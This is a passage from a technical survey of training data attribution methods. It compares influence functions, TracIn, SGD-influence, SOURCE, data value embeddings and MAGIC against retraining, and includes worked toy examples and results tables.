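Cosine similarity and θ-RelatIF both give P and Q the same score, because each example acts in a single direction and the query depends equally on the two directions. ℓ-RelatIF still ranks Q above P, because the two examples would change the model's losses overall by the same amount, but Q's change affects this query more.

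On the 10,000 test digits, θ-RelatIF selected 8,582 different training images, whose labels had an average probability of 0.929. In a network that classified surnames by language, ordinary influence functions selected Russian names that the model misclassified as Japanese, such as Tokovoi and Bakai, as the top examples for the Russian name Vasyukov. RelatIF selected Russian names ending in "kov", such as Gasyukov. People expect similar names to matter, so the fact that RelatIF's examples look like better explanations is weak evidence that they affected the prediction more.

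Barshan and colleagues also retrained the digit classifier without the top example for each of 100 random test images. The effects were:

| Method that chose the example | Rise in query loss | Change in parameters | Change in training losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 0.0106 | 0.039 | 0.879 |
| θ-RelatIF | 0.0084 | 0.004 | 0.080 |
| ℓ-RelatIF | 0.0086 | 0.004 | 0.068 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.0048 | 0.003 | 0.044 |

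The examples that RelatIF chose had about a tenth of the effect on the model as a whole but nearly as much effect on the query. The differences in query loss between the first three methods are too small to distinguish from noise, since each average has a standard error of 0.0023 to 0.0028.

Normalisation discards the size of the effect, so a normalised score cannot be used to estimate the removal effect, and it may hide the mislabelled example that caused an error. Barshan and colleagues accept that someone working with faulty data may want to see both lists. RelatIF also requires an inverse-Hessian-vector product for each training example, while the ordinary influence function requires only one per query.

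Normalisation can nevertheless bring a ranking closer to the one from retraining. Isonuma and Titov fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter language model on mixtures of four small synthetic datasets. In one mixture, the test task was to give the number after a given number. Two datasets contained this task, one with answers in digits and one with answers in words, and the other two contained an unrelated task in the same two formats. Retraining without each dataset showed that the one with the same task and format as the test was the most helpful, followed by the one with the same task in a different format. Cosine similarity reproduced the full order of the four datasets in this mixture and in a second one built the same way. In both mixtures, the plain dot product and TracIn put the dataset with the same task but a different format first, and in the second the dot product ranked the most helpful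 dataset third. The test covered only eight datasets, so it doesn't show how often cosine similarity would match retraining better elsewhere.

When TracIn sums over several checkpoints, normalisation also changes how much each one counts. Checkpoints with large gradients dominate the ordinary sum. Hammoudeh and Lowd's GAS (gradient aggregated similarity) replaces each dot product with a cosine, so only the step sizes weight the checkpoints.

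### Influence at different stages of training

A sum over checkpoints doesn't show when an example mattered. In *Dynamic Influence Tracker*, Xu and Wu (2025) measured this timing for 256 random training examples in each of several small classifiers. They repeated each epoch's training with one example left out and recorded the change in loss. Depending on the dataset and model, between 65% and 98% of the examples had fairly stable influence over time, relative to the others. The rest mattered mainly early, mainly late or at irregular times. Across whole datasets, early and late influence correlated only weakly.

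Influence can also change sign during training. In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) propose measuring influence separately at each stage of training. They trained a small network to list the features of eight living things. The network first learned to separate animals from plants, then mammals from birds, and then individual species such as dogs and cats. The dog example helped the network learn about the sparrow while it was learning what animals have in common, but hindered that learning once the network began to separate mammals from birds.

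To test the timing, they removed the dog example for 100 epochs at different points in a run of 10,000. Removing it around epoch 3,000 harmed learning about the cat most, while removing it around epoch 6,000 helped most. These retraining results are stronger evidence than the match between retraining and the Bayesian influence function, the sampling method they used to track influence. That match is weaker evidence because they chose the method's settings for the main comparison to agree best with leave-one-out retraining.

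Lee and colleagues found similar changes in Pythia language models. Opening and closing brackets were helpful to each other very early in training, but this reversed as the model learned to tell them apart. They also trained a transformer with 3 million parameters and multiplied the loss on repeated patterns of tokens by four for 500 steps at a time. Doing this in the first 1,500 steps delayed or disrupted the formation of induction heads, the parts of the network that continue such patterns, while doing it from step 4,000 or 5,000 made them form sooner. All runs had the same initial parameters and data order, so the difference came from the timing.

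In TracIn, an example's positive and negative effects at different checkpoints can cancel. Suppose its terms at four checkpoints are +4, +1, −2 and −3. Their sum is zero, the same as for an example that never affected the query. The example would look helpful if only the first checkpoint were saved and harmful if only the last were. Lee and colleagues accept that the sum may still describe the cumulative effect correctly, but it does not show the example's role at each stage of training.

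### Choosing checkpoints

Garima and colleagues recommend saving checkpoints where the loss falls steadily, and more often where it falls faster. They advise against using the start of training, when the loss fluctuates, or the period after convergence, when the gradients are tiny. In the digit classifier, scores from one checkpoint in the middle of training agreed better with TracIn over all steps than scores from the last checkpoint did. *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (2026) similarly uses three checkpoints after substantial drops in validation loss, the loss on data held back from training. Isonuma and Titov point out that people often use only the last checkpoint to save work. This reduces TracIn to a plain dot product. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, warns that even using a selection of checkpoints may make the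 estimates less accurate.

The stagewise results suggest choosing checkpoints by the loss on the query rather than the average loss. A model may learn the relevant behaviour during a short period when the average loss hardly changes, and evenly spaced checkpoints can miss that period. According to Hammoudeh and Lowd, a few checkpoints at which the query loss changes a lot generally work better than more checkpoints spaced evenly. But different queries may need different checkpoints, so a developer who does not yet know the queries has to save many.

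The best training period to use also depends on the purpose. Garima and colleagues advise against late checkpoints for general use, but Xu and Wu identified corrupted examples more accurately using influence during convergence than influence over the whole run. This is probably because a nearly trained model fits most clean examples well, so the corrupted ones stand out.

A fast drop in loss is an unreliable guide to the effect of removing an example. TracIn gives an example full credit for a drop in query loss even if later steps would have produced the same drop without it. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, which estimates the effect of leaving out an example at a particular point in training, finds that data from the early and late stages affect the final model most.

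## Differentiating through the training run

TracIn doesn't account for how training on an example affects later steps. A change at one step means that every later step starts from different parameters and computes a different gradient, which may cancel or enlarge the original change. Unrolling methods track the change through to the end of training.

In the earlier toy run, two steps of size 0.5 on two copies of the number 4 took θ from 0 to 3. Removing either copy had the same effect, although their TracIn scores differed. Without the first copy, θ is further from 4 when the second is used, so the second moves θ more and partly makes up for the missing step.

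### The unrolled formula

Suppose that step t uses a batch of b examples and a step size ηₜ, which many papers call the learning rate:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − ηₜ × (average gradient of the batch at θₜ)

Now repeat the run but skip the example z at step s. Leave the weights of the other examples at 1/b and every other step unchanged. Let δₜ be the gap between the new run's parameters and the old run's just before step t. The skipped update opens the gap:

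δₛ₊₁ = (ηₛ/b) × ∇L(z, θₛ)

From then on, both runs use the same batches but at slightly different parameters. If the gap is small, their gradients differ by about Hₜδₜ, where Hₜ is the Hessian of the loss on that batch. Each step therefore changes the gap to

δₜ₊₁ ≈ δₜ − ηₜHₜδₜ = (I − ηₜHₜ)δₜ

Every remaining step multiplies the gap by another such matrix. Multiplying the final gap by the query's gradient gives the predicted change in query loss:

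effect on q ≈ ∇L(q, θ)ᵀ (I − ηₘHₘ) … (I − ηₛ₊₁Hₛ₊₁) × (ηₛ/b) ∇L(z, θₛ)

Here m is the last step and θ is the final parameters. In the toy run, the training loss has curvature 1, so the second step halves any change in the parameter made by the first. Skipping the first copy changes the parameter by −2, which the second step shrinks to −1. Skipping the second copy changes it by −1. The query's gradient at θ = 3 is −1, so the formula gives both copies a score of 1. The true effect of skipping either copy is 1.5, and the difference comes from the curvature of the query loss.

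In a direction with constant curvature h, each step multiplies the gap by 1 − ηh. After 1,000 more steps, about 0.00004 of the original gap remains if ηh is 0.01, and about 0.90 remains if ηh is 0.0001. Early examples therefore affect the final model mainly through flat directions, where later data do little to shrink the gap. In directions of negative curvature, however, the gap grows. With ηh = −0.01, it would grow about 21,000-fold over 1,000 steps, and the approximation, which requires a small gap, would probably fail.

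### Skipping one step or removing the example

*Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* proposes a measure called the trajectory-specific leave-one-out effect for models whose results depend on the order of the data. It is the effect of skipping an example at one step, with the rest of the run unchanged. Full removal instead drops the example from every epoch. The two are the same if training uses each example only once, as it often does for large language models.

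They can differ greatly in longer runs. Suppose the two 4s in the toy run are a single example that training uses in two epochs. Skipping either use raises the query loss by 1.5. Removing both leaves θ at 0 and raises the loss by 7.5. The unrolled scores for the two uses add up to only 2. The sum misses the interaction between the uses. Without the first use, the second would move θ twice as far, so skipping it as well raises the loss more. This example is extreme because the two uses make up all of the training.

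Adding the scores worked well in a less extreme case. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* reports a test on a small network trained on MNIST for three epochs with plain gradient descent. The scores had a high Spearman correlation with the measured effects, both when an example was skipped in the last epoch and when it was removed from all three. Influence functions correlated very weakly with the measured effects in both cases, and gave the same scores for each because they use only the final model.

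### SGD-influence

*Data Cleansing for Models Trained with SGD* (Hara, Nitanda and Maehara, 2019) introduced the unrolled estimate as SGD-influence. SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, is gradient descent on small random batches. SGD-influence estimates the effect of fully removing an example from one particular run, so that every step that would have used the example skips it.

During training, the method saves the parameters, the step size and the list of examples at every step. For each query, it then works backwards:

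1. Start with u equal to the query's gradient at the final parameters.
2. At each step t, add (ηₜ/b) × uᵀ∇L(z, θₜ) to the score of every example z in the batch.
3. Replace u by u − ηₜHₜu and go to the previous step.

Because u is a single vector, the method never has to build a Hessian, and one backward pass scores all the training examples. The pass takes more computation than the training run, since it needs a separate gradient for each example as well as the Hessian-vector products. Each new query needs another pass. Storage is a bigger obstacle, because the method saves a full copy of the model at every step. The largest model anyone had used exact unrolling on by 2024 had 300,000 parameters, according to *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolling* by Bae, Lin and colleagues.

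Hara and colleagues compared SGD-influence and influence-function scores with reruns on samples of 200 training examples from three datasets. They used Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A tau of 0.45 means that about 72% of pairs are in the right order. For logistic regression, the average tau was 0.93 to 0.95 for SGD-influence and 0.70 to 0.85 for influence functions. For networks with two layers of eight units, the values on the three datasets were 0.75, 0.45 and 0.45 for SGD-influence and 0.54, 0.37 and 0.27 for influence functions. The influence functions for the networks used a damping constant of 1.0, which may have hidden much of the curvature.

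To save storage, Hara and colleagues also tried unrolling only the last epoch. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, removing the examples this shortcut ranked most harmful reduced test errors about as much as removing those the full method chose. But the design of the main comparison favoured the shortcut, because the researchers retrained with these examples included for 19 epochs and left them out only in the twentieth. The shortcut also does not measure the effect of removing an example early in training.

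### SOURCE

SOURCE, the method of Bae, Lin and colleagues, replaces the record of every step with a few averages. It divides training into segments and treats the average gradient, the average Hessian and the step size as constant within each one. Over a segment of K steps, a gap that already exists in a direction with curvature h shrinks by a factor of about exp(−ηKh). For examples used during the segment, the method multiplies the average gradient in that direction by

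(1/n) × (1 − exp(−ηKh))/h

An influence function would multiply the gradient by 1/(nh). The table omits the factor 1/n and compares the two multipliers for a single segment of 1,000 steps of size 0.01, so ηK = 10.

| Curvature h | Influence function, no damping | SOURCE | Influence function, damping of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 6.3 | 5.0 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 9.5 | 9.1 |

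In the steep direction, the run is long enough for the parameters to reach the minimum, so SOURCE and the undamped influence function agree. In the flattest direction, the parameters move only a tenth of the way. Damping of 1/(ηK), here 0.1, has a similar effect, so besides providing numerical stability, damping roughly accounts for the limited length of training. As training gets longer, SOURCE approaches the undamped influence function in every direction with positive curvature.

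SOURCE needs only a few checkpoints. EK-FAC gives a set of directions and the curvature in each, so SOURCE can apply the formulas one direction at a time. SOURCE computes curvature and training gradients at every checkpoint, so using six checkpoints takes about six times as much computation as influence functions with EK-FAC. A version that takes less computation averages the parameters within each segment and does this calculation once per segment. SOURCE estimates an average over possible data orders, so it doesn't require a record of when training used each example, but it can't distinguish early from late uses within the same segment.

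Bae and colleagues tested SOURCE on eight regression, image and text tasks. They retrained on 100 random halves of each dataset, at least five times per half, and computed the LDS. When each method could use only one training run, SOURCE had the highest LDS on all eight tasks. Averaging scores over ten trained models helped several methods, and SOURCE then came first on every task except CIFAR-10. Its advantage was greatest for models stopped after three epochs and for models trained first on one dataset and then on another. For the two-stage models, SOURCE scores a first-stage example by shrinking its effect to account for the second stage of training. Influence functions cannot represent the stages, so the researchers had to merge the two datasets to apply them.

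Bae and colleagues also found that an accurate Hessian was important. An earlier method, HYDRA, saves computation by setting every Hessian in the unrolled formula to zero. This leaves dot products between the final query gradient and the example's gradients during training, as if later steps never corrected a change in the parameters.

### Data value embeddings

The query enters the unrolled formula only through its gradient. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* therefore computes the rest of the formula once for each use of a training example and stores the resulting vector, called a data value embedding. A new query then requires one gradient and one dot product with each stored vector.

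The method approximates the Hessian of each batch by multiplying every example's gradient by its own transpose and adding up the results. Working backwards from the last step then gives

embedding of z = η∇L(z) − η × sum over later examples z′ of [∇L(z′)ᵀ∇L(z)] × embedding of z′

where η is the step size at which training used z, and each gradient comes from the step that used the example. The second term subtracts what similar examples teach the model later. A text on quantum computing loses influence if many later texts cover the same subject, and keeps more of it if few do.

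This approximation to the Hessian can be poor. In the toy run, the gradient at the second step is −2, so the approximate curvature is 4 instead of 1. The factor for that step becomes 1 − 0.5 × 4 = −1 instead of 0.5, which would make the first copy appear harmful. Researchers mainly use the approximation with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers and language models.

Each embedding would have as many entries as the model has parameters, so the method first shrinks the gradients with random projection. For Pythia-410M, a language model with 410 million parameters, and 1% of a text collection called the Pile, the embeddings took up 171 gigabytes. LoGRA, an efficient implementation of influence functions, needed about the same space. But LoGRA must recompute every training gradient at the final model, while the embedding method can reuse projected gradients saved during training. With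 those available, one A100 processor computed 668 embeddings a second, compared with 42 examples a second for LoGRA. Both methods took the same time to answer a query.

### MAGIC

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) treats the whole training run as one function from the weights of the training examples to a query loss, and computes its exact derivative with respect to every example's weight. For plain gradient descent, this derivative is the unrolled formula with exact Hessians, summed over all uses of each example. The method also applies to optimizers such as Adam, whose running averages carry information from one step to the next.

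MAGIC computes the derivative exactly, but it still extrapolates from a tiny change in an example's weight to complete removal. In the toy run, it therefore gives each copy of the number 4 a score of 1, while the true effect is 1.5.

Storing every intermediate result would take terabytes even for a model trained on MNIST. MAGIC instead uses REPLAY, an algorithm from *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025). REPLAY saves a few states of the model and optimizer and recreates the others by rerunning the training steps between them, so training must be deterministic. If the algorithm repeatedly divides a run of T steps into k parts, it stores on the order of k × logₖ(T) states and performs the equivalent of 1 + logₖ(T) training runs. For 1,024 steps, dividing in half each time requires about 20 states and 11 runs, while dividing into 32 parts requires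 about 64 states and three runs.

In practice, each MAGIC query takes three to five times as long as training. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, one query took 15 minutes on one A100. TRAK and EK-FAC took 20 to 100 times as long to answer a single query, but their total time hardly rises as queries are added. At 15 minutes per query, MAGIC would need more than ten days to answer a thousand.

MAGIC was far more accurate than earlier methods. Ilyas and Engstrom tested it by removing random 1% subsets of the training data and retraining with the same seed. On CIFAR-10, MAGIC's LDS was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. On Gemma-2B, a language model fine-tuned to follow instructions, it was 0.97, while earlier methods did no better than guessing. MAGIC also predicted the size of the changes in loss, not just their order. Its LDS fell as the share of removed data rose towards 20%, because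 predictions from the derivative are reliable only for small changes.

Because the seed stays the same, these results are not comparable with an LDS computed from models trained with new seeds. MAGIC predicts how one particular model would have turned out. To estimate an example's average effect across seeds, Ilyas and Engstrom suggest running MAGIC with several seeds and averaging the predictions.

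The second limit is that training must be smooth, meaning that a small change in the weights of the data changes the derivative only slightly. Doubling a small change in weight then roughly doubles the change in loss. Engstrom and colleagues found that the derivatives of standard training procedures were often infinite and generally unhelpful. They propose a check that needs only three training runs, which are used to estimate the derivative at two nearby settings and compare the results. If training fails the check, the developer has to find a suitable modification, which can take work. Lee and colleagues, who used MAGIC to study arithmetic learning, also found that the validity of its scores depended on the training recipe.

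One simple remedy is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the resulting model as the starting point. But MAGIC then can't score the data used in those steps. This could be a serious omission, because *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* found that data has exceptionally high influence during a brief period at the start of language model training.

*GUILD* (2026) applies MAGIC to robots that learn from demonstrations, to estimate how each demonstration affected a robot's final behaviour.

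### Sharing a replay between queries

A backward pass through training, called a replay, can start from a weighted sum of several queries' gradients. If it starts from twice query A's gradient plus query B's, the resulting scores are twice A's scores plus B's. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) uses this to estimate scores for many queries with fewer replays than queries.

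Their algorithms measure a chosen set of combinations and approximate each query's scores with the closest mixture of the results. Finding that mixture takes one additional forward pass of differentiation per replay. MAGE chooses combinations that capture as much of the query gradients as possible, to keep the total squared error in the scores small. SPELL adjusts the combinations to give every query equal importance, because the LDS is an average over queries.

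Chen and colleagues tested 500 queries on CIFAR-10 classifiers and on 92-million-parameter language models that they fine-tuned on short stories. They removed random sets of 1% of the training data and retrained with the same seed. With all 500 replays, MAGIC's LDS was 0.91 for the images and 0.995 for the stories. With fewer replays it was:

| How the replays were chosen | Images, 50 replays | Images, 100 replays | Stories, 50 replays | Stories, 100 replays |
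|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPELL | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.55 |
| MAGE | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.43 |
| Random combinations | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.45 |
| Individual queries | 0.22 | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.41 |

SPELL did best in every column, but with a fifth of the replays it reached only about half of MAGIC's LDS. MAGE's LDS was no better than that of random combinations, even though its error on the images was 16% of the overall size of the scores with 100 replays. A few queries with very large scores can dominate the total error, so a method that reproduces those scores well can have a low error and still rank the data badly for most queries.

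By Ilyas and Engstrom's timing, 50 replays for the image classifier would take about 12.5 hours, not counting the forward passes. TRAK and EK-FAC would take roughly 5 to 25 hours. SPELL's LDS of 0.34 is somewhat higher than the 0.25 that Ilyas and Engstrom report for the older methods, although the two results come from separately trained classifiers. So for hundreds of queries, sharing replays loses most of MAGIC's advantage.

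Both MAGIC and its sketched version require the queries before the backward pass. Gunn (2026), in *How to sketch a learning algorithm*, proposes a scheme without this requirement. It tracks higher-order derivatives in random directions during training, then later combines them to predict the result of any query after a small set of examples is removed. The higher-order terms account for interactions between removed examples, which a single derivative per example cannot represent.

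The storage and compute needed for Gunn's scheme grow with 1/ε², where ε is the permitted error. Ignoring other factors, an error of 0.1 requires storing about 100 models' worth of data and using about 100 times the compute of ordinary training. The guarantee also depends on a stability assumption, that the higher-order terms shrink quickly. So far, Gunn has tested this assumption only in a minimal set of experiments with microgpt, a very small language model.

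### When the formula assumes the wrong optimizer

SGD-influence and data value embeddings assume plain gradient descent, but most large models are trained with AdamW, which keeps running averages of each parameter's gradient and squared gradient. At each step, it divides the first average by the square root of the second. If one parameter usually has gradients of 0.1 and another has gradients of 0.001, AdamW moves both by similar amounts, whereas plain gradient descent would move the first parameter 100 times as far. Skipping an example also changes the running averages, which directly affect later steps.

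*How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) derives an unrolled formula for AdamW. The formula tracks the gaps in the parameters and in both running averages, so the backward calculation takes about three times as much memory and computation. Random projection doesn't work here because it mixes parameters that AdamW scales separately, so the method uses a random subset of the parameters instead. For language models, it averages the scores from ten such subsets.

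They trained models with AdamW and measured trajectory-specific leave-one-out effects for 200 random examples per image model and 50 per language model by retraining. For comparison, they used data value embeddings, the efficient version of SGD-influence. The table gives the Spearman correlations with the measured effects.

| Model and data | Step size | Formula for plain gradient descent | Formula for AdamW |
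|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network, MNIST | 10⁻³ | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| | 10⁻⁵ | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 10⁻³ | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| | 10⁻⁵ | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 10⁻⁴ | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.43 | 0.83 |
| | 10⁻⁵ | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, instructions | 6 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.33 | 0.67 |

Matching the optimizer helped in every case, but accuracy still fell as the step size rose. Larger steps take the parameters further from the point at which the formula approximates the gradient, and the resulting errors accumulate over the rest of the run. In the MNIST models, the AdamW formula ranked the examples within batches near the end of training almost perfectly at all three step sizes tested. It ranked examples within earlier batches less well.

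This is discouraging for pretraining, which involves long runs and large steps. The Llama test ran for only 64 steps, using 512 training examples in batches of eight. Its step size was scheduled to rise over the first 100 steps, so training ended before it reached its full value. Deng and colleagues do offer a way to identify unreliable scores without retraining, by estimating each score's error from the original run. In four MNIST settings, the Spearman correlation between the estimated and true errors was 0.83 to 0.89.

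Changing the optimizer can also change the true values of the data. *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (2026) compares Shapley values estimated by retraining with Adam and with plain gradient descent, and finds a correlation of only 0.06. Within a single Adam run, a formula designed for Adam had a correlation of 0.999 with the measured changes in performance, compared with 0.843 for the formula designed for plain gradient descent. These two correlations are for effects within the run, where errors have less opportunity to build up than in a prediction about the final model.

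Scores based on plain gradient descent are less accurate but may still be good enough for choosing data. *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning* (2026) argues that they keep most of the practical benefit, citing comparisons from LESS, an earlier data-selection method. Deng and colleagues found that matching the optimizer also improved selection. They scored candidate examples during training by their predicted effect a few steps ahead, and the AdamW scores led to better models than the plain ones in all four settings. Looking further ahead did not always help. In the fully connected MNIST network, the best distance was 5 steps at a step size of 10⁻², 10 steps at 10⁻³ and 25 steps at 10⁻⁴.

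## Why influence functions and retraining disagree in neural networks

An influence function uses only the final model, so it cannot account for how training reached that model. This hardly matters for logistic regression with a penalty on large parameters, because there is only one minimum to reach. In neural networks, the estimates often have little relation to the effect of removing an example and retraining. Researchers disagree about whether the estimates are flawed or retraining is the wrong standard for judging them.

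### Tests on wider and deeper networks

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, compared influence estimates with the results of retraining for networks of increasing size. They started with Iris, a dataset of 150 flowers from three species, and networks small enough to compute the Hessian exactly. The query was the test flower with the highest loss. Like Koh and Liang, they measured the effect of removing each example by training the finished model further without it, rather than retraining from scratch.

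For a network with one hidden layer of five units, the Spearman correlation between the effects estimated by influence functions and those measured by retraining was 0.97 with weight decay, which penalizes large parameters, and 0.51 without it. Widening the hidden layer from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56. Adding layers also lowered the correlation and raised the highest curvature of the loss. Basu and colleagues suggest that this higher curvature makes the influence-function extrapolation less accurate.

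They then tested standard image networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10. For each query, they measured the effects of the 40 training images with the highest influence. The table gives Spearman correlations for the query with the highest loss, with and without weight decay, and for a query with median loss. Its rows run from the shallowest network to the deepest.

| Network | MNIST, highest loss | MNIST, median loss | MNIST, highest loss, no weight decay | CIFAR-10, highest loss | CIFAR-10, median loss | CIFAR-10, highest loss, no weight decay |
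|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.35 | – | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.09 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| ResNet18 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.69 |
| ResNet50 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.14 |

The small convolutional network has about 2,600 parameters, like the one in Koh and Liang's successful test. Weight decay improved agreement between influence estimates and retraining for every network on MNIST but reduced it for VGG13 and ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, so it is not a reliable fix.

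Even for the small network, how closely influence estimates matched retraining depended on the choice of examples. In a separate test with weight decay, the correlation ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 across queries. It was also much lower for 100 training images with modest scores than for the 100 with the highest. Basu and colleagues called influence functions fragile because their accuracy depended heavily on such choices.

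Their largest test used ResNet50 and ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training images. For two random queries, the correlations were below 0.15. But when they trained the model for the same two extra epochs on all the images, the loss on one query fell by 0.679 and the loss on the other rose by 0.066. No images had been removed, so extra training alone can change the loss by more than removing one image is likely to. The low correlations could therefore come from bad estimates, bad measurements or both.

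### A reply about the measurements

In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (2023), Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues repeated the Iris experiment 50 times for each network size and found no statistically significant effect of width or depth. They point out that Basu and colleagues reported no statistical tests. However, Epifano and colleagues retrained only the last layer and computed influence only for its parameters. Training the last layer with the earlier layers frozen is a convex problem, so their test may have missed some of the effect of depth.

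On larger networks, their results agreed with the earlier ones. Only a small fully connected network on MNIST had a significant correlation, and accuracy fell sharply as the number of parameters grew.

Epifano and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the method of evaluation. They show two sets of estimates that both have a Spearman correlation of about 0.85 with the measured effects, although one set matches the effects well apart from scale and the other differs considerably. They also tracked the query loss while they continued training with one example removed. The loss settled smoothly on Iris but jumped on MNIST, which suggests that the MNIST model had left its original minimum. If so, the measured change includes much more than the effect of removing the example.

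They rightly conclude that these tests do not show that influence functions are inaccurate. But the tests are too unreliable to show that the estimates are accurate either, and there is still no evidence that influence functions can predict the result of retraining large networks.

### Five sources of disagreement

Bae and colleagues separate the causes of the disagreement by going from retraining to the influence estimate in five steps. Each step changes one thing and accounts for one part of the total difference.

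The warm-start gap is the difference between retraining from the initial parameters (a cold start) and continuing from the trained ones (a warm start). Suppose a model has two parameters, a and b, which both start at 0. One training example requires a + b = 2 and the other requires a − b = 2. Gradient descent ends at a = 2 and b = 0, which fits both. Without the second example, a cold start ends at a = 1 and b = 1. A warm start stays at a = 2 and b = 0, because these values already fit the remaining example perfectly. It therefore keeps a − b = 2, which the model learned entirely from the second example.

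The proximity gap comes from damping, which penalizes movement away from the trained parameters. In the toy model with examples 1, 2 and 6, removing the 6 moves θ from 3 to 1.5. With a damping constant of 1/3, θ moves only to 2.

The non-convergence gap arises when training stops before the minimum. Suppose the toy model stops at θ = 1. Continuing without the 6 raises θ to 1.5, although removing the 6 should lower θ. The rise comes from the extra training, which would have taken θ to 3 with the 6 included. Bae and colleagues regard the change due to extra training as a nuisance, since the aim is to measure the example's effect.

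The linearisation error comes from extrapolating from a tiny change in a training example's weight to its complete removal. In the toy model, this error makes the predicted changes a third too small.

The solver error comes from computing the inverse-Hessian-vector product only approximately, for instance by stopping LiSSA too early.

Bae and colleagues call the first three parts gaps rather than errors because each is the difference between the exact solutions to two different problems. Only linearisation and the solver introduce approximations.

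### The proximal Bregman response function

The first three steps lead to the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF), which earlier sections mentioned as a standard for testing EK-FAC. Let θₛ be the trained parameters, whether or not training had converged. The PBRF is

the θ that minimizes (1/n) × [D₁(θ) + … + Dₙ(θ)] − ε × L(z, θ) + (λ/2) × ‖θ − θₛ‖²

with ε = 1/n for the removal of one example.

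The first term keeps the model's predictions on the training data close to what they were. For each training example, D is the Bregman divergence between the new prediction y and the old prediction yₛ. If ℓ is the loss as a function of the prediction, then

D = ℓ(y) − ℓ(yₛ) − ∇ℓ(yₛ)ᵀ(y − yₛ)

The term D is the amount by which the loss at the new prediction y exceeds a straight-line extrapolation from the old prediction yₛ. For half the squared error, D equals ½(y − yₛ)², which doesn't depend on the example's real target. For cross-entropy, D has the same effect as training on the old model's predicted probabilities instead of the real labels. D is never negative and is zero when the predictions are unchanged, so the trained model is already optimal when ε = 0, even if its training stopped early.

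The second term pushes the model to do worse on z, which offsets the weight z had in training. The third term, the damping penalty, keeps the parameters themselves close to θₛ.

In the converged toy model, without damping, the PBRF for the 6 is θ = 1.5, the same as after retraining. If training stopped at θ = 1, the PBRF is −1.5. The change from 1 to −1.5 is now in the right direction, but its size is 2.5. If training were finished, removing the 6 would lower θ from 3 to 1.5, a change of size 1.5. The PBRF removes the effect of unfinished training, but it does not predict how the finished models would differ.

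### How closely the estimates match the PBRF

For each network, Bae and colleagues chose 20 random training examples and removed them one at a time. After each removal, they retrained from scratch for the original number of epochs, with the same initial parameters and batch order. They also solved each intermediate problem by training for half as many epochs, starting from the trained model. They computed the influence estimates with LiSSA and the damped Gauss-Newton matrix.

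The next table gives the size of each part of the difference, measured as the average distance between the two models' outputs on the training data. The scales differ between models, so values are comparable only within a row.

| Model and data | Warm start | Proximity | Non-convergence | Linearisation | Solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, cancer diagnoses | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
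| Fully connected network, clothing images | 2.97 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Autoencoder, MNIST | 20.74 | 14.33 | 11.41 | 0.00 | 0.31 |
| ResNet-20, MNIST | 4.43 | 4.06 | 4.94 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Small transformer, news text | 57.93 | 30.76 | 61.68 | 5.00 | 3.32 |

The three gaps account for most of the difference in every network, so a better solver or a more exact extrapolation would have done little to bring the influence estimates closer to retraining. Non-convergence contributed the most for the transformer, which trained for only ten epochs.

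Bae and colleagues also compared changes in test loss. These are the Spearman correlations with the influence estimates for networks trained on a tenth of MNIST:

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Continued training | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

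With only 20 examples, correlations between unrelated rankings would vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.23. The correlations with retraining from scratch are therefore no better than chance, though they do not rule out a weak relationship. Part of the disagreement may also come from randomness in retraining. The correlations with the PBRF are far above chance for most networks, but not uniformly high. For LeNet, the Pearson correlation was 0.93 but the Spearman correlation was only 0.52, which suggests that the estimates captured a few large effects and ranked the small ones poorly.

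Some of the causes depend on how the network is designed and trained. In a perceptron trained on the same images, wider layers reduced the linearisation error, and longer training reduced the non-convergence gap. Weight decay reduced all five parts of the disagreement. Unlike Basu and colleagues, Bae and colleagues found no strong relationship between the disagreement and depth. More damping reduced the linearisation and solver errors but widened the proximity gap, so it makes the PBRF easier to estimate but moves it further from retraining.

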